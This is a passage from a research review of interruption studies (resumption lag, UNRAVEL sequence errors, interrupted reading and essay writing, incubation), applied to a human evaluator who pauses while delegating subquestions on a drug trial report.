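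Results from a harder task are less clear. Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption* (2004), gave 96 students the tank-planning task from the earlier study by Trafton and colleagues and interrupted them for 30 to 45 seconds at a time. A warning came two, four, six or eight seconds before each interruption. During the warning, half the students could still see their plans, while the others saw a blank screen. Those who could see their plans resumed reliably faster than the others only when the warning lasted eight seconds. Even then, the difference seems to have arisen because the blank-screen group got slower, perhaps because their minds wandered during the wait. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an idle delay slows people down than that looking at their plans for eight seconds helps them resume.

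Preparation also takes time. The two-second pause in the Tower of London saved about two seconds afterwards, so the students gained nothing overall. The eight-second warning that Trafton and colleagues gave took more time than it saved. The evaluator could still gain time, because half a minute spent on a note might save her several minutes of rereading. In the Trafton study, 62 per cent of participants' preparatory remarks were about what to do next and 38 per cent about what they had just been doing. This suggests that "Next, find out how the plan treats dropouts" is probably a better note than "have read as far as page nine", although she could easily write both.

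### Extending the curve to a day

Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about waits longer than a minute, and the curve from their video-recorder experiments does not justify any. Extended to longer waits, their formula gives a lag of 2.1 seconds after five minutes, 2.6 after an hour and 3.2 after a day. One of Ought's question trees ran for more than two months, and by this formula the judge at the top would have taken about four seconds to resume the case.

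Other tasks show how little the formula can tell us even about waits of under a minute:

| Task | Interruption | Usual time between actions | Time to first action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder (Monk and colleagues) | 3 to 13 seconds, following an aeroplane | 0.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Tower of London (Hodgetts and Jones) | 6 seconds, mood form | 2.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Tower of London (Hodgetts and Jones) | 18 seconds, mood forms | 2.7 s | 6.1 s |
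| Tank planning (Altmann and Trafton) | 30 to 45 seconds, classifying radar contacts | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |

After an 18-second wait, the formula predicts a lag of 1.6 seconds, but the Tower of London students needed almost four times as long. The tank planners were away for longer than the students but resumed faster. The task evidently affects the lag more than the length of the wait does, at least within this range, so a curve from one task can't be applied to another.

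A deeper problem is that the resumption lag ends with the first click, which requires a student to know only which button comes next. A card beside the monitor listed the details of the show throughout, the cursor reappeared where the student had left it, and the same steps recurred in every trial. A student who had forgotten everything could have worked out the next click within seconds. The curve stays low partly because people forget slowly after the first few seconds, and partly because forgetting delays the next click so little in this task.

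The evaluator has to recover an argument. If she has forgotten why the dropouts matter, she must read that part of the report again and repeat the inference, which could take minutes. Her costs are therefore unlikely to follow a smooth curve. While she still remembers, she probably needs a few seconds, and once she doesn't, she needs however long it takes to reconstruct her reasoning. If the chance that she has forgotten is p, her average cost per pause is

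(1 − p) × time to remember + p × time to reconstruct

If remembering takes three seconds, reconstructing takes five minutes, and the chance of forgetting is 10 per cent, resuming takes an average of 33 seconds, of which 30 come from the rare occasions when memory fails. These inputs are only illustrative, but the conclusion holds for any similar values. A longer wait harms her mainly by making her more likely to forget, and the video-recorder experiments provide almost no evidence about that effect.

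Findings on somewhat longer waits are mixed. According to Hodgetts and Jones, Gillie and Broadbent (1989) interrupted a computer shopping game with arithmetic and found no harm after either 30 seconds or two and three-quarter minutes, while Lahlou and colleagues (2000) found that two-minute interruptions disrupted text editing more than half-minute ones. Monk and colleagues think Gillie and Broadbent missed the effect because they measured performance over the whole task, and because most of the fading is over after 30 seconds. This is plausible, but it also means that any difference in effect between the shorter and longer interruptions was too small to notice in that game.

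Within the measured range, the time needed to resume rises fastest at the start of a wait, so several short waits add more resumption time than one long wait of the same total length. If students normally click every 0.95 seconds, six ten-second waits add about 3.1 seconds altogether, while a single one-minute wait adds about 0.9. This is an argument for batching subquestions that don't depend on one another, provided the evaluator's memory behaves similarly.

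### When the task changes during the wait

The video recorder and the puzzles, apart from the disks that changed colour, stayed as they were while people were away, but many tasks change during an interruption. An air traffic controller who looks away for half a minute returns to aircraft in new positions, and remembering the old positions perfectly would not be enough. According to a theory called threaded cognition, people in this situation have to inspect the scene again and reconstruct what is going on.

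Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, examined when people start to rely on reconstruction. Their 110 participants watched twelve slowly moving dots, five red and seven black, and tried to track the red ones. On most trials, arithmetic problems then hid the display for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving. When the dots reappeared, they were all black and motionless, and participants had to pick out the five that had been red. Longer interruptions made participants slower and less accurate. After 30 seconds they found 2.5 of the five on average, hardly better than the 2.1 expected from guessing.

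Each participant also took two other tests. One measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, by having people remember letters between sums. The other measured how quickly they could find a letter F among similar shapes. Labonté and Vachon used this visual search test as a stand-in for reconstruction, since someone who has lost track of the dots has to look for likely candidates. People who were good at visual search resumed faster after interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds, but the evidence was unclear for 5-second interruptions. They had no such advantage on uninterrupted trials, so they weren't simply quicker at everything.

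This looks like a partial shift from memory to reconstruction at around 15 seconds. People with better working memory identified more dots correctly after every length of interruption, including the longest. Those with better visual search were faster but no more accurate. The effects on speed were small, with the two abilities together explaining about 6 per cent of the differences in speed between people after the longer interruptions. The dots also moved slowly. If they had travelled further, memory of their old positions might have been less useful, so the 15-second figure may not apply to other displays.

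The drug report doesn't change while the evaluator waits, but a subanswer can make her next step pointless. If she stopped just before examining the dropouts and then learns that the trial didn't assign patients at random, she has to reconsider the whole case instead of resuming where she was. She still has to remember the doubts that the subanswer doesn't address. If the result with the dots applies to her, skimming the report will help her resume sooner but won't make her verdict more accurate.

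An AI agent could also go on revising the report during the wait, so that the evaluator comes back to a text that no longer matches her memory or her notes. She would then have to find out which of her objections still apply before resuming any of them. The simplest precaution is to save the version she was reading, show her that one first, and mark the changes so that she can review them afterwards.

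## The UNRAVEL experiments on losing one's place

An evaluator can return to the drug report within seconds and still make a sequence error, by skipping a check or repeating one. The video-recorder students sometimes made such errors, but there were too few of them to measure the error rate well. In *Momentary interruptions can derail the train of thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick used a task designed to measure sequence errors and found that interruptions of less than three seconds doubled their rate.

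### Seven questions in a fixed order

In the task, each letter of the word UNRAVEL names a step. The screen shows a letter and a digit, one of them inside a box and the other above or below it. One character is underlined or in italics, and one is red or yellow. At each step the student answers one question by pressing one of two keys. A new letter and digit then appear and the student moves on to the next question, going back to U after L. *Explaining the Validity of the ASVAB for Job-Relevant Multitasking Performance* (2023), a paper on the US military's aptitude test, lists all seven questions. If the screen shows an X in the box and a red, underlined 9 above it, the correct keys are as follows:

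| Step | Question | Possible keys | Correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Is a character underlined or in italics? | u, i | u |
| N | Is the letter near the start of the alphabet or far from it? | n, f | f |
| R | Is a character red or yellow? | r, y | r |
| A | Is a character above or below the box? | a, b | a |
| V | Is the letter a vowel or a consonant? | v, c | c |
| E | Is the digit even or odd? | e, o | o |
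| L | Is the digit less or more than 5? | l, m | m |

Every question has an answer on every screen, so the student can't tell from the screen which question is due. Someone who has just answered the R question should press *a* here. Pressing *c* skips A and goes to V, and pressing *r* repeats R, so both are sequence errors. Pressing *b* is an error within a step, because the student answers the right question incorrectly. No two steps share a key, so you can tell from each keystroke which question the student was answering.

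The researchers score each step against the one before it. A student who goes from U to R and then to A has made only one sequence error, because A correctly follows R. The software doesn't tell students when they make a mistake, so someone who skips a step carries on from the new place.

### Why the place is lost and the skill is not

The 2014 study interrupted 300 students about every six steps with a short typing task. They made sequence errors about twice as often after interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds as they did on uninterrupted steps, and about three times as often after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds. Errors within a step did not increase. In *Procedural error and task interruption*, a report to the US Navy, Altmann and Hambrick (2021) point out that finding a ringing phone and turning it off can take long enough to make a mistake more likely.

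Doubling or tripling the error rate adds few errors, because uninterrupted students rarely lose their place. In *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection*, Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann (2015) describe an UNRAVEL experiment in which uninterrupted students skipped a step about 1 per cent of the time and hardly ever repeated one. If the students in the 2014 study were similar, they still resumed at the right step after the great majority of interruptions.

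Interruptions made students lose their place more often, but did not make them misjudge more vowels or colours, as they should have if students had been generally flustered or inattentive. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick conclude that interruptions harm memory for one's place. While a student works without a break, attending to one step brings the next to mind. An interruption moves the student's attention elsewhere and breaks this chain. The student still knows the seven rules, which are well learned and don't depend on what happened a few seconds ago.

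After an interruption, the student has to work out which step comes next. Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, model this as recalling the last step completed and then using it to retrieve the next one from memory. If the student mistakenly recalls an older step, they repeat something they have already done. If they recall the right step but retrieve a step beyond the next one, they skip a step. This second error can happen because each step is linked in memory to several of the steps after it, though most strongly to the next.

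Tamborello and colleagues built a similar computer simulation, in which a simulated student tries to remember the last step by recalling it repeatedly during the interruption. Occasionally the first attempt recalls a slightly earlier step instead. Each later rehearsal then strengthens the wrong memory, and by the end of the interruption it is the strongest one available. An evaluator who spends a short wait telling herself "I've done the dropouts" could come back more certain of it, whether or not it is true.

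The simulation's average error rates matched those of the real students fairly well (R² = 0.87), so its explanation is possible, but others could be too. The two models differ on whether people recall their last step every time or only after an interruption. Tamborello and colleagues can cite the near absence of repeated steps in uninterrupted work as evidence for the second view, since this is what one would expect if people don't normally need to look back.

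A small pilot study in Altmann and Hambrick's report also distinguishes keeping one's place from typing skill. They compared 25 sleep-deprived people with 27 rested people. The sleep-deprived group resumed at the wrong step more often, but made no more typing slips during the interruptions.

### Longer interruptions

In *Effects of interruption length on procedural errors* (2017), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick varied the length of the interruption from 2.7 to 30 seconds. According to Altmann and Hambrick, the length affected sequence errors but again did not affect errors within a step. It affected repeats of the step just before the interruption differently from repeats of earlier steps and from skips. Altmann and Hambrick conclude that in tasks like giving medication, where repeating a step can be disastrous, nobody should interrupt the person immediately after that step.

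Radović and Manzey (2019), in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing a Procedural Task*, had people work through a similar task with a sequence of eight steps. Participants made sequence errors after 6.8 per cent of short interruptions and 22.3 per cent of long ones. Having an acronym to help them remember the order made no difference, presumably because people can use an acronym to work out what follows each step but not which step they last completed.

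The memory-for-goals model, in which memories fade with age, could explain why the length of an interruption matters. Suppose a student takes three seconds per step. When they return from a three-second interruption, the memory of the last step is three seconds old and the memory of the one before is six. The older memory is twice the age of the newer, so the two are easy to tell apart. After a 30-second interruption, their ages are 30 and 33 seconds. If the student has retrieved both equally often, the model's formula gives the newer memory a lead of ½ ln(6/3), or about 0.35, after the short interruption and ½ ln(33/30), or about 0.05, after the long one. This rough illustration ignores rehearsal, but it shows how someone could remember both steps well and still not know which came last.

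On this account, an evaluator's memories of her last few checks would be almost equally old after an hour's wait. She would have to order them by something other than freshness, such as the logic of the argument or her notes.

### Whether practice helps

Altmann and Hambrick had 224 people perform the task in two sessions on separate days and found that sequence errors after interruptions increased with practice. Their explanation is that practised people finish each step sooner, so their memories of recent steps are closer together in time and harder to tell apart. In the example above, a student who needs only 1.5 seconds per step returns from a three-second interruption with memories 3 and 4.5 seconds old, and the newer memory's lead falls from 0.35 to 0.20.

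Altmann extends the argument to nurses in the World Economic Forum's *Stop interupting experts at work, the results could be fatal* (2017). Other things being equal, an experienced nurse who moves quickly through the steps of giving a drug will remember them less accurately than a slower novice. Altmann acknowledges that other things often aren't equal, because experts have probably found ways of keeping their place. People in their second session of a laboratory task are also far from expert. Still, an evaluator who has judged two hundred reports and does the routine checks without much thought may need at least as much protection from interruptions as a beginner.

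In two studies reported in *The benefits of practice with interruptions is step-specific* (2020), people using a system through which doctors enter their orders had to resume repeatedly from the same step, and they made fewer errors the more often they did so. The improvement seems to have come from a learned link between the interruption and that particular step, rather than a general skill at resuming. This may be why practice didn't prevent errors among the UNRAVEL participants, whose interruptions came at random. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (2026), however, people interrupted more often during another multistep task made fewer sequence errors in the interrupted tasks. The number of interruptions ranged from 24 to 214 across the groups.

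These results suggest that an evaluator might benefit from always stopping at the same place. For instance, if she sends her subquestions only after finishing the section on dropouts, she could learn what comes next when she returns. That would be harder if she stops wherever a question occurs to her, which is the normal way to delegate.

### Stopping between groups of steps

If stopping between subtasks is better than stopping in the middle of one, some gaps between subtasks may also be better places to stop than others. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*.

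Hirsch and colleagues had 48 psychology students judge whether single digits were odd or even (subtask A), above or below 5 (B), and close to 5 or far from it (C). Each trial consisted of six subtasks in a set order, such as ABA CBC. On most trials, a letter task interrupted the student before the second, third or fourth subtask. It lasted two seconds for half the students and four seconds for the others. The researchers expected students to divide the six subtasks into two groups of three, and the data supported this. Even without an interruption, students slowed down at the fourth subtask, as if preparing for a new group.

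All the interruptions came between subtasks. Those before the second and third subtasks fell within a group, and those before the fourth fell between groups. Among the 42 students in the final analysis, an interruption delayed the next response by 0.49 seconds before the second subtask, 0.64 before the third and 0.52 before the fourth. Hirsch and colleagues had predicted that the gap between groups would be the best place to interrupt. The delay there was shorter than before the third subtask, but no shorter than before the second.

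One explanation they offer is that a person who has finished a group can remember it as a single item. Someone interrupted before the fourth subtask needs to recall only that the first group is done, while someone interrupted before the third has to recall two separate subtasks. For the evaluator, this would favour finishing all her checks on how the trial was run before sending a question about the registered plan. But the advantage in the experiment was about an eighth of a second, and where the interruption fell had no reliable effect on sequence errors, which matter more to her.

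Interruptions increased sequence errors overall. Students chose the wrong subtask 7.3 per cent of the time after an interruption, compared with 1.5 per cent at the same points in uninterrupted trials. As in the UNRAVEL studies, errors within a subtask did not reliably change.

The effect of duration was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). In their text, Hirsch and colleagues give sequence error rates of 4.0 per cent for two-second interruptions and 4.8 per cent for four-second ones, but these don't fit well with the overall rate of 7.3 per cent. The increases in their table, which average about 4.5 percentage points after two seconds and 7.2 after four, do fit. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence against an effect of duration, because the two durations were only two seconds apart, different students received each, and the sample was large enough to detect only large effects.

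### A check that only seems finished

Suppose the evaluator has opened the drug report's table of results by hospital to look into her doubt. She stops to send her subquestion about the registered plan before she has worked anything out from the table. When she returns, she remembers the table and believes she has dealt with it. She moves on and does all the other checks well. Her written verdict contains four careful pieces of reasoning, and nothing in it shows that she skipped a fifth.

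If her errors follow the UNRAVEL pattern, testing whether she can assess randomisation or read a table of results would not reveal the problem, because she can do both. Someone would have to find out whether she did them on each report. Repeating a check is much less serious for her than repeating a dose of medication is for a nurse, and may even reveal something she missed the first time.

The main weakness of the comparison is that UNRAVEL deliberately gives students no cues to what they have just done, because the researchers needed a lot of errors to study. The evaluator does have cues, such as the report's page numbers, the three subquestions she sent, and perhaps some highlighted passages. A checklist would show her exactly where she was if she ticked off each check as she finished it.

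A list of steps may not be enough to keep an evaluator's place if she doesn't tick them off. Hirsch and colleagues kept the full order of subtasks at the top of the screen, except during the interruptions, and their students still lost their place. The list showed what the six subtasks were but not how many the students had done. Each subtask also appeared twice, so a student who remembered having just done a B might not know which B it was. An evaluator who uses a list of standard checks could have the same problem if she judges several similar reports in a day. She may clearly remember checking how a trial assigned its patients, but be thinking of the trial in the previous report.

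In other respects the evaluator's position is harder than the students'. They followed a fixed sequence, so students who remembered the last step could work out the next one, and those who skipped a step came to it again a few seconds later. Much of the evaluator's reasoning has no set order. She could remember that she had just looked at the dropouts and still not know that she meant to look at the hospital next, and if she forgets, nothing in the task will bring her back to it.

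Some evidence suggests that the ability UNRAVEL measures matters outside the laboratory. In a study of 428 people, Altmann and Hambrick found that performance on the task accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in scores on tests of abstract reasoning. In unpublished work with a large technology company, performance on the task also predicted how managers rated software and network engineers for accuracy and attention to detail, whereas a standard reasoning test did not. These findings suggest that evaluators will differ in how often they lose their place, and that a reasoning test may not identify the ones who need the most help. Because the findings are correlations, they don't show that helping someone keep their place would improve their judgement.

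## Interrupted reading, essay writing and problem solving

Someone can resume at the right step and still do the rest of the work less well. UNRAVEL couldn't detect this, because each of its questions has a right answer that doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Essays and reading tests are closer to an evaluator's work, because doing them well depends on how the parts fit together. Psychologists have used both to test whether a pause makes people's thinking worse or only slower.

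### Essays with interrupted plans

Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014), in *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, had 54 students outline and write three essays each. The students got 12 minutes for the outline and 12 for the writing. They wrote one essay undisturbed, another with interruptions during the outlining, and another with interruptions during the writing. Each interrupted phase contained three one-minute breaks for sums or word puzzles, which didn't count towards the 12 minutes. Two graders who didn't know which essays had been interrupted marked them on a six-point scale. McPherson, in *Interruptions impact the quality of creative work*, reports the averages:

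| When the interruptions came | Score | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.71 | 315 |
| While outlining | 3.13 | 307 |
| While writing | 3.06 | 282 |

The middle row is the most worrying for an evaluator. These students had 12 undisturbed minutes to write and produced essays of about the usual length, but the essays were worse because the damage to the plan carried over into the writing. A supervisor who checked an evaluator's verdicts only for signs of haste, such as unusual brevity, would miss this kind of damage.

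Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the lower scores. *Stop Interrupting Me! Distractions Kill Writing Quality* (Foroughi, 2014) describes a second experiment that allowed students up to 20 minutes instead of 12. Everyone finished early, and interruptions still lowered scores by about half a point. The students had time to repair their essays but didn't use it, presumably because they didn't know anything was missing. If evaluators are the same, giving them more time won't undo the harm.

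Werner (2014), in *Toward a Theoretical Framework for Predicting Overall Quality Effects of Interruptions*, a dissertation from the same laboratory, found that interrupted students produced less developed outlines and that the gaps carried over into their essays. When students thought aloud, their comments showed that they had trouble rebuilding the context they had been working in. Werner attributes this to the context being mostly in their heads, whereas in a procedural task much of it is on the screen.

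Werner also found that frequent interruptions did more damage than one long one. Werner suggests this may be because people who lose everything in a long interruption go back to the beginning and rebuild the context, while people returning from a short one carry on from where they stopped without recovering what led up to it. If so, an evaluator who has been away for two minutes should reread the start of the argument she was following, even if she feels able to continue from the last sentence. The same explanation would be another reason to batch subquestions.

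### Remembering the facts and missing the connections

Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, ran three experiments with 24 students each. The students read four-paragraph SAT passages on a computer, one paragraph at a time, and then answered eight questions on each passage. In the interrupted condition, they did sums for 15 seconds after each of the first three paragraphs. These interruptions were mild by the standards of this report, because they were short, they came at natural breaks in the text, and the students read at their own pace.

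In the first experiment, students answered 10.8 of 16 questions correctly when they read without a break and 9.0 when interrupted. Every question required them to connect different parts of the passage. In one passage, for example, the author argued that science teaching had given children some knowledge of scientific results but practically no ability to think scientifically. Students had to identify his attitude to this teaching, or decide what he would most want to know about science education today, and no single sentence contains the answer to either question.

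The second experiment added questions about whether the text had made a particular claim. Interruptions barely changed scores on these questions, which averaged 6.50 out of 8 without interruptions and 6.46 with them. Scores on the questions about connections fell from 5.42 to 4.38. The contrast is large, though some of it could be due to the passages, which were different for the two kinds of question.

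In the third experiment, some interruptions began with 15 seconds of blank screen before the sums. With this pause, students got 5.58 of the 8 connecting questions right, compared with 5.63 without interruption and 4.54 when the sums came immediately. Foroughi and colleagues think the students used the blank time to finish working out how the paragraph fitted with the earlier ones. The students may instead have used it to form a mental bookmark, as the tank planners in Trafton and colleagues' study seem to have done with their warning.

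The evaluator's doubt about the hospital is this kind of connection. The table gives results by hospital, the summary gives a fall of 9 points, and she has to combine the two to see that most of the evidence comes from one hospital. If she sends a subquestion as soon as she reaches the bottom of the table, she may not have finished combining them. When she returns, she will probably still remember how many patients took part and what the main outcome was, so she could easily conclude that she has forgotten nothing. Doing well on a quiz about the report's facts would reinforce this mistake.

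These results look oddly uniform, though. In the first experiment, none of the 24 students did better when interrupted. The reported statistics imply that the difference between a student's two scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 questions. Luck alone should produce a standard deviation of two questions or more on two sets of 16 multiple-choice questions, with students getting roughly 60 per cent right, so several students should have scored higher with interruptions just by chance. The essay results are similarly uniform. According to Foroughi, 96 per cent of participants did worse when interrupted, 4 per cent did the same and none did better, although essay marks usually vary a good deal with the topic and the grader.

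The published figures don't explain this. Until an independent laboratory repeats the experiments, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the size of the effects or to assume that they apply to every evaluator. The broader claim, that a pause can disrupt a connection someone is still working out without making them forget the facts, is more plausible, partly because some of the evidence cited against it is consistent with it.

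### Long-term working memory

Foroughi and colleagues designed the reading experiments to test a theory that Ericsson and Kintsch proposed in 1995. Short-term memory holds only a few items, and demanding work quickly displaces them. Yet skilled people keep track of far more and cope well with interruptions. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that they do so by storing the state of their work in long-term memory as they go, together with cues for retrieving it. They called this long-term working memory. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise*, points out that it is a learned way of using the ordinary memory system, not an additional system.

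Some of the evidence came from chess. Masters who see a position from a real game for five seconds can reproduce it far better than beginners can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Psychologists at first assumed that masters kept a handful of pointers to familiar patterns in short-term memory. In 1976, two sets of experiments showed that memory for the positions survived interruptions that should have wiped out such pointers, which suggested that the masters had already stored the positions somewhere more durable.

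This memory skill doesn't transfer well from one purpose to another. Delaney cites a woman with no experience of chess who learned to memorise positions in about 50 hours of practice. What she stored let her put the pieces back but didn't help her play. Similarly, an evaluator who can recite a report may be unprepared to judge it, because she needs to have stored the facts in relation to the question she is trying to answer.

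Ericsson and Kintsch treated ordinary adults as expert readers and relied on experiments that Glanzer and colleagues had published in the early 1980s. Participants stopped reading a text to do arithmetic or read something unrelated, then continued. Unrelated sentences inserted into a familiar text slowed them by about 0.4 seconds per sentence, but they later answered questions about the text as well as people who had read it straight through. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that reading could be "completely disrupted for over 30 s with no observable impairment" of comprehension. If that were true of everything an evaluator does with a report, waiting would delay her without impairing her work.

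Oulasvirta and Saariluoma (2006), in *Surviving task interruptions*, tested the theory in four experiments with Finnish students. Each text had a heading and eleven sentences on a subject such as the French Revolution or the world's oil resources, and the computer showed one sentence every six seconds. Halfway through, the students spent 30 seconds checking multiplications. Afterwards they judged whether the text had made certain claims. The true claims were reworded, so recognising a phrase was not enough, and the false ones were plausible claims the students might have heard elsewhere.

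In the first experiment, 24 students gave the same number of correct answers with and without the interruption. In the second, half of another 24 did the multiplications as fast as they could, which left them little chance to rehearse the text, and there was still no reliable loss. In the third, it made no difference whether the multiplications were easy or hard, even when students had counted the letter p while reading and so remembered less of the sentences. Readers apparently don't need to keep repeating a sentence once they have understood it. In the video recorder and Tower of London tasks, by contrast, harder work during an interruption made people slower to resume.

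In the fourth experiment, students saw one sentence every 2.5 seconds, about the fastest pace that students in a pilot study could tolerate. This time the interruption lowered their scores by about 1.5 correct answers out of 36. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma expected this, because at that speed people have too little time to store what they read along with good cues for retrieving it.

Most of the loss was in sentences the students read after the interruption. They gave about 1.25 fewer correct answers on those and 0.3 fewer on the sentences they had read before it. According to the theory of long-term working memory, they couldn't recall the first half of the text well enough to connect the second half to it. The experiment was small, and the comparison between the two halves was not planned in advance. But the first new thing the evaluator reads after a wait is the subanswer, so if the result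 holds for her, the subanswer is what she is most likely to understand poorly.

### Why pauses spare some kinds of understanding

The disagreement is partly about what counts as comprehension. Foroughi and colleagues object that each question in the earlier experiments could be answered from a single line. For example, readers had to name an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter, which the text had said contained hydrogen. The Finnish students also had to recognise individual claims. When Foroughi and colleagues asked questions of that kind, they found no harm either, so the two sets of results agree on this point.

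Time to think also matters, since interruptions did harm when readers had 2.5 seconds for each Finnish sentence but not when they had six. The sentences had 8 to 11 words, so six seconds each comes to roughly 95 words a minute, which is leisurely even for a language with words as long as Finnish ones. At 2.5 seconds it comes to about 230 words a minute, close to the speed at which adults usually read English. Someone reading a long report at an ordinary pace may therefore be nearer to the faster condition, in which interruptions did harm.

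This explanation may hold even though the SAT readers could take as long as they liked. A reader who presses the space bar on reaching the last word may not have finished thinking about the paragraph, and the blank 15 seconds gave them time to do so. Perhaps a single fact needs a second or two of attention to be remembered after an interruption, while a connection between two paragraphs needs several seconds more.

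An earlier study, *Long-term working memory and interrupting messages in human–computer interaction* (Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, 2004), shows that pace is not the only thing that affects how much people remember after an interruption. People listened to a text of about 100 words for a minute, repeating it aloud as they heard it. They then either sat in silence for 30 seconds or repeated a different text, and finally recalled as much of the first as they could. The pace was about the same as in the leisurely reading condition, but repeating speech aloud leaves little attention for thinking about it, and free recall is harder than recognition. In the first experiment, 12 people recalled 16 per cent less after repeating the second text than after silence. In the next experiment, which required participants to keep four texts in mind, the loss was 8.5 per cent.

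In the first experiment, people also made more claims that neither text contained, about 0.7 per text after an interruption compared with 0.3 after silence. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma attribute these errors to people using prior knowledge to fill gaps in a text they had stored poorly in memory. An evaluator who has read dozens of trial reports knows what they usually contain, so after a wait she might wrongly remember that the current one described how the researchers dealt with missing data.

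A third experiment, with 18 people, varied the subject of the interrupting text. People remembered 3.7 of the main text's 12 points when the interruption was on an unrelated subject, and 3.0 when it continued the main text. In the second case, they also sometimes reported details from the wrong text. When the interruption was on the same subject but didn't continue the main text, recall fell to 3.25, but this difference wasn't reliable. If the evaluator fills a wait with other work, another report on a blood-pressure drug is probably a poor choice, and so is a different assistant's summary of the same trial.

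Familiarity with the subject should protect a reader from the effects of interruption, because she can connect new information to what she already knows. The Finnish texts covered things that students had met at school. People who had to stop mid-sentence while reading difficult, unfamiliar texts lost between one and two seconds, several times as much as Glanzer's readers. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma suggest that a scientist may take in a paper's methods section faster than its conclusions, because methods are similar across papers while conclusions are new each time. Our evaluator can probably pause after a paragraph on randomisation without forgetting it, but she is more likely to forget a paragraph on why this drug should affect blood pressure, because she knows no cardiology.

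*Do Interruptions Affect Writing and Reading?* (Foroughi, 2016) reports that interruptions also impair the recognition of facts in people with low working memory capacity, so the reassuring evidence doesn't apply to everyone.

### Whether the thought is lost or only hard to reach

Delaney and Ericsson (2016), who defend the theory of long-term working memory, interpret the SAT results differently. In *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, they argue that interrupted readers had stored the text but had trouble retrieving it when they resumed. They also note that interrupted students got 84 per cent as many answers right as uninterrupted ones, whereas 15 seconds of sums after each paragraph should have severely impaired comprehension if readers depended on short-term memory. With five options per question, guessing would yield about 3 correct answers out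 of 16. After subtracting these from both groups' scores, the interrupted students' score was still more than three quarters of the uninterrupted students'.

Delaney accepts that long, demanding interruptions have small but reliable effects even on chess players, and argues that the surprising thing was always how much people retained. This is a fair reply to the claim that the theory is wrong. It is less comforting to someone who relies on the evaluator's verdict, since losing a sixth of her correct conclusions would be serious.

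The dispute over why the evaluator loses a connection affects which remedy would work. If she never finished making it, only something she does before the wait can help, because afterwards there would be nothing to remind her of. If she finished it but can't recall it, a good cue on her return should be enough. The blank 15 seconds fit the first account better, although a mental bookmark made during that time would fit the second.

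Some help after the interruption does seem to work. *Mitigating the Effects of Reading Interruptions by Providing Reviews and Previews* (2021) describes pilot studies of short summaries meant for students who read electronic textbooks on the move. After an interruption, readers preferred a review of what they had already read, but a preview of what was coming helped their comprehension more. Evaluators may therefore ask for something other than what helps them most. For the drug report, a preview might be a line noting that the next section covers how the researchers handled dropouts. It would give her something to look for, but it couldn't remind her of a doubt she hadn't written down.

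The quickest precaution is for the evaluator to stop for 15 seconds before sending a subquestion and ask herself how the last thing she read bears on the report's conclusion. She can write down the answer if it is worth keeping. In an hour's judgement with three waits, this would take less than a minute, plus the writing, and it would help whichever of the two explanations of what goes wrong is correct.

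### When a break helps

Many people have given up on a problem and seen the answer the next morning. Psychologists call this incubation. Stuhlmüller's puzzle that someone solves in the shower is an example. If breaks improve thinking, an evaluator's waits might help her.

Sio and Ormerod pooled 117 studies of incubation in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009). On average, people who set a problem aside for a while did modestly better than people who worked on it continuously, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The gains were largest on divergent thinking tasks, which have many possible answers, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. They were smaller on puzzles that require a single insight, such as finding a word that goes with three others. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when they filled the break with demanding work.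 On the word puzzles, light work during the break helped more than rest.

There are two common explanations for incubation, in which a break helps people solve a problem. One is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. The other is that people get stuck on a bad approach, and a break lets them forget it. If the second is right, incubation comes from the same forgetting that the interruption studies treat as harmful, and whether forgetting helps depends on how good the forgotten thought was.

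There is little reason to expect a wait to improve how an evaluator weighs evidence she has already collected. Some psychologists proposed a stronger version of the first explanation, claiming that people choose better between complicated options, such as cars or apartments with many features, after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberate thought. Such choices are more like judging a report than listing uses for a brick is, because the person has to weigh many pieces of information at once. Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the claim with 399 participants in *On making the right choice* (2015) and found no such advantage. They also pooled the earlier studies and found positive results only in the small ones.

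Breaks can also improve memory. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite work in which a pause between coherent episodes helped people remember the episodes, probably by making them more distinct. They also mention experiments in which interruptions improved performance. A wait might therefore help even an evaluator who has no unresolved reasoning when she pauses, though evaluators seldom delegate at such a moment.

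Most of the evaluator's work doesn't resemble the tasks that people do better after a break. Someone who returns to a word puzzle needs only the three words in front of them, so forgetting an earlier attempt does very little harm. The evaluator needs what she has already worked out, because she is comparing a table with a summary, applying a rule about dropouts and keeping track of unresolved doubts. Interrupted work on SAT passages and essay outlines is therefore a better model for hers than listing uses for a brick.

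One part of her job does resemble listing uses for a brick, because she has to think of what could be wrong with a report before she can check it. She might think of other explanations for a fall of 9 points, such as a faulty monitor, patients who changed their diet, or a hospital that recruited unusually ill people. After an hour on the report, she may have run out of ideas or be too focused on the dropouts to think of anything else. Doing something undemanding while she waits could then help her think of another explanation, provided that she has kept a list of the earlier ones.

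Nobody seems to have tried this with people who judge reports, and incubation experiments usually count solutions or ideas, not the doubts that people forgot in the meantime. Adding waits to an evaluation in the hope of inspiration would be a mistake. But when a wait is unavoidable and she has written down her open questions, she could reread the report for a few minutes when she returns, before she looks at her notes or the subanswer. If the hospital seems odd to her again, she has a better reason to take the doubt seriously.

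## Doctors interrupted while reading scans and treating patients

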